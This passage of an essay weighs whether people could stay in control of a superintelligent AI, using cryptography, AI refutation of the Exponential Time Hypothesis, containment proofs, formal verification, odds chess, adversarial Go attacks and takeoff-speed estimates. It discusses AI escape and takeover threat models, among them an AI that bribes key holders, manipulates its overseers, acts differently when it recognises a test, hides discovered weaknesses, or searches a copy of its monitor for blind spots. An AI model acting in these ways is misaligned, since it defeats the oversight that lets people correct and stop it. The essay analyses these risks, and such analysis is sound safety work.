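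That last figure offers limited reassurance because it applies only to a computer that erases information as it works, which in theory a computer needn't do, and to an attacker who tries every key. A cleverer attacker would look for a method that skips most of the keys, and the physical argument against trying them all doesn't rule one out.

### Outside the game

A guarantee covers only the game as its designers modelled it. An Arbital article describes a machine that plays tic-tac-toe against a human who knows the game, so it can only draw. But if the machine can switch its transistors to act as a radio, it might get onto the Internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human in the face. The pairing rule would still be right about tic-tac-toe, but its designers had considered only the worst outcome of any legal move, and the machine was choosing from a much larger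 set of actions, some with worse outcomes.

The one-time pad has a similar weakness, because someone has to keep the key. An AI that could learn nothing from the ciphertext could still bribe the key holder, pretend to be a colleague who had lost the other copy, or point a camera at the recipient's desk.

This is a strong reply, but the pad is still more than another list of blocked tricks. The designers with a 99% chance of blocking each of 200 routes had only a 13% chance of blocking them all. The user of a pad has three conditions to protect, and a 99% chance of protecting each would give about a 97% chance of protecting all three. There are countless ways to steal a key, so guarding it still takes some foresight. But a key is a small object that people can lock in a safe and burn after use, and protecting it is much easier than outthinking everyone who might study the messages.

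Physical limits apply to every strategy an AI could use, because everything it does takes place in the physical world. But people may have the laws wrong or may not know all of them, just as the 11th-century householders didn't know the physics behind the air conditioner. The speed of light and the conservation of energy have survived so many tests that they are probably the safest assumptions to make. But they rule out few of the things people fear, since an AI can lie to its operators without breaking any law of physics.

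### Hard problems

One-time pads are inconvenient because the two parties need a shared key as long as all the messages they will ever exchange. Most encryption uses short keys, which an attacker with unlimited computing power could break. Its users rely on certain mathematical problems taking far too long to solve.

Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* recounts that in 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo raised the possibility that strangers can't securely agree on a secret over a public channel. Perhaps any mathematical problem with enough structure to let them do so also has enough structure for an eavesdropper to recover the secret.

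A guarantee that rests on a hard problem therefore still depends on predicting that a more intelligent opponent won't find a fast method, and the evidence for that is mostly that people haven't found one. Bill Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, was open about relying on this kind of evidence in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Lance Fortnow. One of his examples is the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Researchers widely believe that no method is much faster than the known one, whose running time grows with the square of the length of the list. Gasarch's reasons for agreeing were that many people had tried to beat it and that this was "just my opinion".

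Years of failed attempts by good mathematicians are reasonable evidence that the next good mathematician will fail. They say much less about a superintelligence.

### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A widely used assumption of this kind failed in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list. Each condition has three options, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every assignment of true and false takes about 2^*n* steps. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that for some constant *c* > 0 every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps. A stronger version, SETH, holds roughly that as the conditions get longer, no algorithm does much better than trying every assignment.

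Computer scientists used the two hypotheses to argue that many other problems were also hard. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow admitted that nobody could be completely confident of SETH but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a faster algorithm. Fortnow gives the running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out smaller factors, it is

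2^(*C* · *n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*))

for some constant *C*. The exponent is *n* multiplied by a quantity that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. For any *c* that a defender of ETH might name, the exponent eventually falls below *cn*, so ETH is false, and SETH falls with it. A Claude model had found a similar algorithm on 16 October with no human input, according to Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Both companies produced proofs that a computer has checked.

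Every hardness result that assumed ETH or SETH lost its support. The results may still be true, as Fortnow points out, but researchers now need other reasons to believe them. The algorithm also doesn't speed up the solution of many other difficult problems. The best methods for the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest route through a set of cities, still take about 2^*n* steps, because rewriting the problem as a 3-SAT puzzle adds too many variables.

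P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, was still open in early December 2026. Settling it in favour of easy solutions would require an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time grew like a fixed power of *n*, and OpenAI's algorithm is nowhere near that. Even such an algorithm might not break real encryption. Knodel (2026) observes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that this would depend on how efficient the algorithm was.

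The new algorithm has no practical use either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best running time is just an exhaustive search for any puzzle with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms.

So no lock opened in October. But the people who trusted ETH had made the kind of prediction that step 4 warns against. They predicted what a better searcher would fail to find, and the prediction failed when better searchers looked.

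### Better attacks and better proofs

Researchers published new attacks on cryptography in 2026, though these are still impractical. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that nobody had yet deployed. The attack roughly halves the scheme's security measured in bits, which a designer could in theory repair by doubling the key size.

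At the end of November, Anthropic published a method, found by a Claude model, for attacking two newer encryption standards with a quantum computer. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that a panel of cryptographers estimated the attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations even at the lowest security level. The panel advised organisations to combine schemes built on different mathematical foundations so that a single break can't defeat all of them, which is sensible for anyone who can't tell which assumption will fail.

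A defender may also not learn that a defense has failed. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) reports that unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the US National Security Agency to urge a faster move to new encryption. Those companies warned the authorities, but a hostile AI that found a weakness would have good reason to hide it.

AI has also proved some assumptions of hardness. In October 2026 OpenAI found a way to multiply *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers in about *n*^2.25 steps, and the next month it proved this optimal for methods built from basic arithmetic operations. Gasarch recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he thought someone might or might not improve on the October result, but it never occurred to him that anyone would prove it optimal.

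A defender with capable AI might therefore hope to replace today's unproven assumptions with proofs. This would be hard for encryption, because a proof that no fast algorithm breaks even one scheme with short keys would also prove that P and NP are different, which is a long-standing open problem.

### The argument from the halting problem

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued mathematically that no program could reliably tell whether a superintelligence was about to harm people. If they are right, a guarantee over all strategies is impossible in principle.

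Their proof builds on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can solve it in every case. Suppose a program called Halt could. Somebody could then write a second program that runs Halt on its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if Halt outputs "stops" and stopping if Halt outputs "runs forever". Halt would be wrong about the second program whichever answer it gave.

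Alfonseca and colleagues reduce this problem to the problem of detecting harm:

1. Suppose that a program called Harm can tell, for any program and any input, whether running it will harm humans.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*, and write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then carries out some harmful action.
3. The new program harms people only if *T* stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful action.
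4. So Harm's verdict on the new program would reveal whether *T* stops. Since no program can do that for every *T* and *I*, Harm can't exist.

They then assume that a superintelligence could run any program at all, including ones like this, and conclude that nobody can contain it.

The proof is correct, but it is about a test that works on every program, and designers can choose which program to build. For example, nobody can write a general test for whether a program will halt, but a first-year student can prove that a program that prints the numbers from 1 to 100 will halt.

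Alfonseca and colleagues use "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping, to illustrate how hard it can be to tell whether a program will stop. They noted that nobody had been able to show whether about 40 programs with only five working states ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining five-state program with a computer-checked proof. There is still no general method, and the six-state problem remains open. But the collaborators only had to settle a specific set of programs, and they used different arguments for different ones.

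The impossibility result also depends on how the paper defines containment. A control system has to stop the machine when it would do harm and allow it to act otherwise. Without the second requirement, the result would not hold, because a control system could refuse to run any program it had not proved safe. It would reject many harmless programs, including some useful ones, but it would never run a harmful one.

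The argument also doesn't depend on the machine's intelligence. It applies to any device that can run arbitrary programs, as Alfonseca and colleagues recognise when they remark that nobody can prove a phone app won't set off a nuclear war. People use phones anyway, and Alfonseca and colleagues accept that phones have a "practical safety" that might not extend to a superintelligence. That is a fair worry, but it is based on the machine's abilities rather than the halting problem.

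Alfonseca and colleagues considered formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. They thought it worked only for highly restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains. In their view, it could not help with a machine that takes the state of the world as its input and is written in a general-purpose language, though the objection about language is less convincing now.

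### How far machine-checked proofs reach

Programmers normally look for bugs by running a program on many inputs. A proof can cover every possible input, including those a superintelligence might design, so its guarantee holds for all strategies. Until recently, such proofs took experts years to write.

That changed in October 2026, at least for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that, for 239 specified ways of calling these libraries, the proofs address whether the program will exit normally, without a crash or a memory error. The proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes. There are more than 2^500,000,000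 such inputs, too many to test one by one.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report, says the proofs total about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines of proof. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, as one would expect when someone tries to prove a false statement.

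The same month, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof covering everything a Linux program does from start to finish on the x86 processors that most PCs use. The proof is about the machine code itself, so it holds even if the compiler that produced the code had bugs. Machine code is as general-purpose as a language can be, but it was still possible to prove something about one particular program.

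People don't have to trust the AI that writes such a proof, but they do have to check that it proves the statement they wanted. Szeider checked this for OpenAI's refutation of ETH and found that the formal statement expressed the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound. For a mathematical theorem or a program that mustn't crash, the statement may be short enough for a person to read.

The proofs also depend on a model of the computer. Claude's proofs use a mathematical description of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and a real chip can depart from that description. In 2014 researchers showed that a program could alter memory it had no permission to touch by rapidly and repeatedly reading neighbouring rows until some stored bits flipped. A proof that assumed memory changes only when a program writes to it would not have ruled this out.

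All of this is about ordinary software. Engineers could use the same methods to prove that the code running a neural network multiplies its numbers correctly and never crashes, but the proof would not show whether the network was planning to deceive them. For image classifiers, researchers can sometimes prove that no slight change to a particular picture's pixels will change its label. That property is easy to write down, but nobody has an exact definition of "never harms anyone" that a proof checker could use. Alfonseca and colleagues' point about the state of the world also applies here, because whether a message does harm depends on who reads it.

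Verification is more useful for the software that confines an AI than for the AI itself. If a confined superintelligence could send files only to a verified program, no file it wrote could crash that program, as long as the hardware matched the model used in the verification. But if the program delivered the AI's messages to people, it would also deliver manipulative ones.

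## When a weaker player can beat a stronger one

Defenders may still win even if they can't find a defence guaranteed to work against every strategy. When Kasparov plays an amateur, both start with the same pieces and neither can practise against a copy of the other. People opposing a superintelligence might have far more resources than it does, know of a weakness in it, or be lucky.

### Starting with extra pieces

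A strong chess player can make a game more even by starting without one of the pieces, which players call giving odds. Since 2024 the developers of the chess engine Leela have let people play versions of it that give odds, and some of the world's best players have played them. In the table, "3+2" means the human started with three minutes and gained two seconds per move.

| Date | Human player and rating | Leela started without | Time | Score (human to Leela) |
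|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara (close to Liang's) | a knight | mostly 3+2 | 7 to 3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang (2687) | a knight | mostly 3+2 | 4½ to 9½ |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin (2473) | a knight | 60+30 | 4½ to 3½ |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana (world no. 2) | a knight | 3+2 | ½ to 8½ |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura (world elite) | a knight | 3+2 | 2 to 14 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura (world elite) | a rook | 3+2 | 4½ to 9½ |
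| November 2025 | 17 players (average 2166) | a rook | 90+30 | 9 to 22 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong (over 2700 at blitz) | a queen, while Xiong lacked a knight | 3+1 | 20 to 14 |

A knight's head start against Leela Chess Zero was enough for Navara in March 2024, but not for the equally strong Liang nine months later. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the change to a new neural network, which the developers had trained specially for games in which Leela starts a piece down. Liang lost six of the ten games played at 3+2 (three minutes per player, plus two seconds per move). In the four slower games, he won one and drew three.

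More time helped other players too. Benjamin, IBM's grandmaster consultant for Deep Blue's 1997 match, was rated far below Caruana, but he had an hour for each game plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela usually moved within two seconds. He won two games, drew five and lost one. Caruana, who had three minutes for each game plus two seconds a move, managed only one draw in nine games. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the odds programs, reported both results in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025).

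The November 2025 event gave each human 90 minutes and an extra rook, and Leela still won 18 of the 31 games and lost only five. From these results, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that in slow games, a player rated about 2400 would break even against Leela with an extra rook, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 would break even with an extra knight. Kaufman is fairly sure that, with no handicap, Leela would beat any human in every game, apart from perhaps one draw in many thousands.

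Players who beat Leela usually do so by simplifying the game. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler lists the five rules Navara had set himself: keep the king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position quiet, avoid creating weaknesses, and watch the clock. None of these rules requires predicting Leela's next move. Exchanges help because they increase the relative value of the extra piece. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, explains that being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4, so the program avoids even exchanges and keeps the position complicated. Its opponents must play very accurately to prevent this. In the November event, nobody won a game with an accuracy score below 97%, and some players lost with scores above 90%.

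A large enough head start can therefore make up for a great difference in skill, but experts have been poor at guessing how large it must be. Nakamura expected the extra rook to make more of a difference than it did and was surprised to lose the match. Losing did him little harm, but people couldn't safely use trial and error to learn how much of a head start they need over a superintelligence.

Chess also limits how Leela can make up for its missing knight. It can take the opponent's pieces or promote a pawn, but it can't buy another knight or persuade someone to give it one. An AI that began with few resources could earn money or copy itself onto more computers, so an early advantage over it might not last.

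### Blind spots in Go programs

KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go in 2022, was far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) described a program that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games but lost to amateurs. The Elo system can't represent these results, because it gives each player a single number, and the amateurs would have to be rated below KataGo, KataGo below the attacking program, and the attacking program below the amateurs.

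The attacker leads KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects its mistake only one move before the capture. Humans can easily teach a novice to avoid the trap. Searching for longer helps KataGo surprisingly little. The attacker still won 72% of the games when KataGo searched 10 million steps per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

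Wang and colleagues found the trap by machine search. Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves, but the attacking program learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, and it could query the copy's neural network to see which replies were likely. It started against early, weaker versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. It first learned to make KataGo pass too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked that trick and searched again, and this time the program found the ring. The second search used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training.

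Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, then studied the attacker's games and learned to set the trap without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and even won after giving the program nine extra stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Unlike Leela's opponents, who needed extra material to compete with a stronger player, a player who knew about the ring could give a stronger player extra material and still win.

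KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the trap to its training. The original attacker soon lost almost every game, but after further training it won 47% of its games against a newer KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined this defence and two others. One was to train KataGo and an attacker against each other in turn for nine rounds, and the other was to build a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. They then trained new attackers.

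| Defended program | Its search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

More search protected the nine-round program against the attacker in the table, whose win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 steps. But a different attacker won 42% of games against the same program at 65,536 steps. Gleave told Scientific American that these new attackers were also weak players and that the team had beaten them fairly easily.

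Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. The 91% came from a different mistake, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Pelrine also learned to exploit this by hand. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, some attempts failed because Pelrine had to keep the score fairly close while preparing the trap.

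Supporters of the argument against anticipation can reply that no human outwitted KataGo by foreseeing what it would do. Go players had been practicing with it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. A machine found them by playing a vast number of games against an unchanging copy of KataGo, where losing had no consequences. This supports step 4, because people had failed to foresee weaknesses that a beginner can understand.

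But the KataGo example also suggests that defenders could search a copy of an AI for weaknesses instead of relying on foresight. The AI's makers have such a copy and could search it before they need to use any weakness they find. This would be useful only if the AI behaved the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. KataGo does, but an AI that could recognise a test might not.

KataGo also doesn't learn from its defeats, so the same trap keeps working against it. Tseng and colleagues found that training a program to resist any one fixed attack took little compute, and they suggest defences that update during play. A superintelligence that learned from experience would probably fall for a trick only once or twice, but that might be enough if the trick gave people time to shut it down.

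The same method could help an AI against people. Many safeguards are fixed programs, and an AI that obtained a copy of the software monitoring it could search that copy for blind spots. The results from Go are not encouraging for defenders. In the nine-round training, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, but the attacker that later won 81% of its games had used less than 5% of the computation spent on the program it beat.

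### Pinball and the limits of prediction

Even an opponent without blind spots can't predict everything. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, illustrates this with a simplified pinball table, where a ball bounces without friction between three disks. The player tries to keep the ball between the disks for as many bounces as possible.

Two shots travel along parallel paths a tiny distance *e* apart. Each disk has radius *R*, and the gap between disks is at least *L*.

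1. The two balls hit the curved edge of the disk at slightly different places, where the surface faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least *e*/*R*.
2. A bounce doubles this difference, so the balls leave on paths that are at least 2*e*/*R* apart in angle.
3. By the time they have travelled a distance *L* to the next disk, they are at least (2*L*/*R*) × *e* apart.

With *R* = 2 cm and *L* = 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold at each bounce. An error of 10^−10 metres, the width of an atom, grows to about 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball aimed at the centre of the next disk could miss it completely. After another bounce or two, the ball could be almost anywhere on the table. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from aiming much more precisely than the width of an atom, so even a superintelligence couldn't plan a longer sequence of bounces.

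Systems in which small errors grow like this are called chaotic. Better measurement helps only a little. Aiming a million times more accurately adds fewer than nine extra bounces, because each bounce multiplies the error by five. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the weather as an example. Detailed forecasts become useless after about ten days, when historical averages for the place do better. A superintelligence might find patterns in chaotic systems that people have missed, including reliable statistics, but it couldn't recover most of the detail.

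They suggest that chaos might also make people harder to manipulate. Single neurons can behave chaotically, but whether the whole brain does is still an open question. If it does, even a superintelligence couldn't always predict how someone would respond to a message.

A person who is hard to predict may still be easy to steer. Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim again, and avoid the parts of the table where the motion is chaotic, instead of calculating 12 bounces ahead. If a player can aim to within a tenth of a millimetre, the error is at least 1.25 cm after three bounces and over 6 cm after four. With the same accuracy, a player who could catch the ball and aim again after every three bounces might keep control indefinitely. Similarly, swindlers don't have to predict a whole conversation, because they can use each answer to decide what to try next.

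Chaos therefore mainly limits plans that nobody can adjust once they have begun. It would limit an AI that had to act in secret and could correct its course only by doing something its guards might notice. It would also limit the guards if they couldn't change their safeguards after setting them. When both sides can adjust, the advantage goes to the one that sees and acts sooner, which would probably be the AI.

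Luck helps the weaker side most when neither side can predict or correct anything. If people could somehow make the outcome depend on whether it rains in London a month from now, a superintelligence would have hardly any advantage over someone with a book of weather records. But the complications Leela creates are harder for its opponents than for Leela, because a better player can see further through a complicated position. A disordered situation helps the weaker side only if extra skill doesn't help anyone understand it.

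### A small advantage, many times over

An AI might not need to be much better than people to beat them if it could compete with them often enough. The online essay *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that an AI could take control by being only slightly more consistent at making decisions than any combination of humans opposing it.

The essay uses the example of a team video game with ratings from 0 to about 14,000, and assumes that each 1,500 points a player gains multiplies their team's odds of winning by three. A top player rated 12,000 points above the others in an average game has eight of these 1,500-point advantages, so their team's odds would be 3^8 to 1, or 6,561 to 1. With only one of these advantages, the player's team would win 75% of the time, and the weaker team would still win one game in four.

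The essay also defines intelligence as the ability to choose what happens despite opposition. The more intelligent side then wins by definition, but people would still have to find out whether a machine better than them at science and planning was also more intelligent in this sense.

Repetition strengthens the argument. Suppose an AI has a 55% chance of winning each contest against people, there are no draws, and one result doesn't affect the next. In chess, that is a rating advantage of only about 35 points.

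| Number of contests | AI wins more than half | AI wins at least one | AI wins every one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0.63 | 0.9998 | 0.001 |
| 101 | 0.84 | almost 1 | almost 0 |
| 1,001 | 0.999 | almost 1 | almost 0 |

If the side that wins more contests gets its way, a slight advantage becomes decisive, but only after hundreds of contests. The results in the other two columns depend far more on the rules than on skill. An AI that needs only one success will almost certainly get it within 11 attempts, while an AI that people can stop for good after one failure will almost certainly fail.

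A head start can be added to the same example. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, of which the AI has 10 and people have 90. They stake one unit on each contest, and continue until one side has everything. If the AI starts with *a* of the *N* units, its chance of ending up with all of them is

(1 − *r*^*a*) / (1 − *r*^*N*), where *r* = 0.45/0.55

This comes to 87%, although people began with nine times as much. If the contests were even, it would be 10%.

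People would do much better with fewer, larger contests. If each contest were for 10 units instead of one, the AI would lose everything by losing the first, and its chance of winning overall would fall from 87% to 21%. A side with more resources and slightly less skill should therefore try to settle the matter early and avoid a long series of small contests, even if each one looks harmless.

The assumption that the odds stay fixed is unrealistic, because both sides can learn. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for beating the version that gives up its queen for a knight. Leela scored over 86% against strong players in the first 300 games, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Even then, only Xiong managed an even score, and he lost more games than he won on his first day. But Leela's developers were learning too. A knight handicap was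 enough for Navara in March 2024, but it was soon too small for Nakamura.

### Early advantages and second chances

Some of these conditions would favour people at first. They own the computers that an AI runs on, they can test copies of it, and switching it off while it has few resources would be the kind of early, large contest that a slightly weaker side should want. But they could lose these advantages without a major defeat. Their advantage shrinks each time they give an AI more money, access or responsibility, and an AI that keeps learning becomes less and less like the copy they tested.

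Most of the human successes in these games also depended on people being able to lose many times first. Kaufman recalls in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Damas Clásicas, 2025) that the grandmaster David Paravyan played well over a hundred blitz games with an extra knight before winning one. The program that taught Pelrine the ring began with random play and lost constantly. People who lost control of a superintelligence might never regain it, so they might not get a second attempt.

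The AI might not get a second chance either, if people shut it down for good after its first attempt. Chaos or a blind spot could then ruin its only plan. But if the developers fixed only the fault they could see and ran the AI again, it could keep trying, and it wouldn't need to be more intelligent than its guards to beat them eventually.

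## How far ahead the AI is and who helps the humans

In the chess comparison, an amateur plays alone against a world champion. People opposing a superintelligence would probably have help from other AI systems, and they could have studied the machine while it was weaker. Either advantage could narrow the capability gap, and nobody can be confident that the AI will win unless the gap is wide.

### Faster minds and better minds

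Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner is an example of weak superhumanity, in which a mind is only faster than a human's. Strong superhumanity means a better kind of mind, with ideas that no human would reach at any speed.

Overseers have more options against a weakly superhuman AI, because they could understand all its plans given enough time. They could divide the reading among thousands of people, or pause the AI until they caught up. Pausing helps much less against a strongly superhuman AI, just as an amateur who took a week over every move would still lose to Kasparov.

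Greater speed and a better mind can be hard to tell apart in practice. Deep Blue followed rules that a patient person could work through with a pencil, so its only advantage over that person was speed, but anyone playing it at a normal pace was still at a disadvantage. A large enough lead in speed is as good as a better mind unless the slower side can take as long as it needs.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, thinks Yudkowsky is far too confident that AI systems will understand many things people don't. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, argues that AI's speed and low cost could transform the world well before AI needs a superhuman understanding of it. He originally added that AI would by then have made human work on alignment obsolete, but he later retracted that part. (Alignment research tries to give AI systems the goals their makers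 intend.)

### The developmental stage

Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter describes an early stage of development in which the programmers are "smarter, more creative, more cunning than the AI" and can change its code without its consent. At this stage the programmers are like Kasparov playing an amateur, so Vinge's Principle gives them no reason to distrust their own foresight.

Good behaviour during this stage proves little, because a weak AI may have no way to get what it wants except by doing the tasks people set it. Yudkowsky made this objection to Hibbard's happiness-seeking machine.

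The chapter treats the end of the developmental stage as a single event, but machines have overtaken people one skill at a time. They surpassed the best human chess players almost 20 years before the best Go players. An AI's makers could therefore still be more cunning than a machine that is already much better than them at mathematics.

It matters a great deal whether AI first becomes good at research or at manipulating people. Yudkowsky seems to expect that an AI capable of world-changing research would also be very good at manipulation. Christiano thinks either skill could come first, but that research is more likely to, because developers train AI mainly for research and have many systems work on it together. If Christiano is right, there may be a period when AI can do valuable safety research and people can still argue with it on fairly equal terms.

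### A jump or a climb

Yudkowsky expected the developmental stage to end abruptly. His chapter compares it to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Each splitting atom caused *k* others to split, on average. While *k* was below 1, the reaction died away. The physicists added layers at a steady rate, but Enrico Fermi, who led the work, calculated that the reaction would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers, when *k* reached 1.

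Suppose, similarly, that each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements. The first improvement will then lead to about 1,700 before the process stops. If the average is 1.0006 instead, the expected number of improvements keeps growing, and developers might notice nothing unusual as they moved from the first case to the second.

This shows that growth can start suddenly, but not that it must be fast. At 1.0006, the number of improvements per round doubles only about every 1,150 rounds. That happens quickly in a reactor, where a round takes a tiny fraction of a second. But a round of AI research might require weeks of training, in which case doubling would take decades.

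In December 2008, during a blog debate with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, Yudkowsky set out his position in *What I Think, If Not Why*. He predicted that an AI would at some point become able to improve itself strongly and would then gain a vast amount of ability, a process he called "FOOM". He expected the AI to reach this point no later than when it could write its own textbooks on AI, and probably well before.

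He also thought the rise would look fast to people if it happened at all. A processor running at 2 gigahertz performs about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century, a range he considered narrow on a scale of computing steps. But he said his argument would still hold if the rise took two years rather than a week.

Hanson expected progress to come from many small advances that competing teams would copy, sell and combine. He accepted that machines might make the whole economy grow extremely fast, but doubted that one project would outgrow everyone else. He pointed out that if a FOOM took two years and became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

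Another reader of the essay doubted there would be any threshold. A program that learns to make its own loops run faster can improve itself once, then gains nothing more from that trick. Programmers had used such tools for decades, and the reader expected machines to take over the rest of the work gradually.

When AI improves quickly, even a short delay leaves the humans' AI helpers much weaker than a hostile AI. The Elo formula roughly illustrates this. If the defenders' best AI is always six months behind the hostile one and both improve by 100 rating points a year, the hostile AI leads by 50 points and its expected score in a contest is 0.57. If both improve ten times as fast, the same six months amount to 500 points and an expected score of 0.95. At 20 times the original pace, the expected score is over 0.99.

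### The pace in 2026

Progress has already sped up at least once without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the top score on an index combining many tests of AI rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Around then, developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026) describes a further jump with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in early 2026. Anthropic was confident that the gains it could identify came from human research, though it would not publish the details.

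By the autumn, AI seemed to be doing much more of the work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

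The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of this evidence could plausibly be read in several ways.

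Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working to double the overall pace:

1. AI improves through better methods and through more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve about two to three times as fast as before.
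2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × computing power).
3. Getting two to three times the discoveries without extra computing power therefore takes about four to nine times the labour.
4. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12.

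If better models speed up the research that produces still better models, Cotra's "naive extrapolation" reaches superintelligence within a year. But the square root in step 2 also slows this process, because each further doubling of the rate of discovery requires four times as much labour unless computing power for experiments grows faster too.

So far, the AI's advance looks more gradual than sudden, since AI has taken over research bit by bit and people still direct it. But it is also more local than Hanson expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump with Mythos. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, so outsiders might not know how far behind they were.

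Defenders can fall behind within months. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a hardened test network in every completed run. Eight months earlier, the institute had reported the first model to beat a weakly defended network. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the AI a head start.

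### AI on the human side

Christiano agrees with much of Yudkowsky's argument. He expects AI to become "wildly superhuman" eventually. He also thinks people would have very little chance of keeping control if an incredibly powerful AI with the wrong goals were running on a server farm. But he thinks Yudkowsky leaves out the other AI systems that would exist by then.

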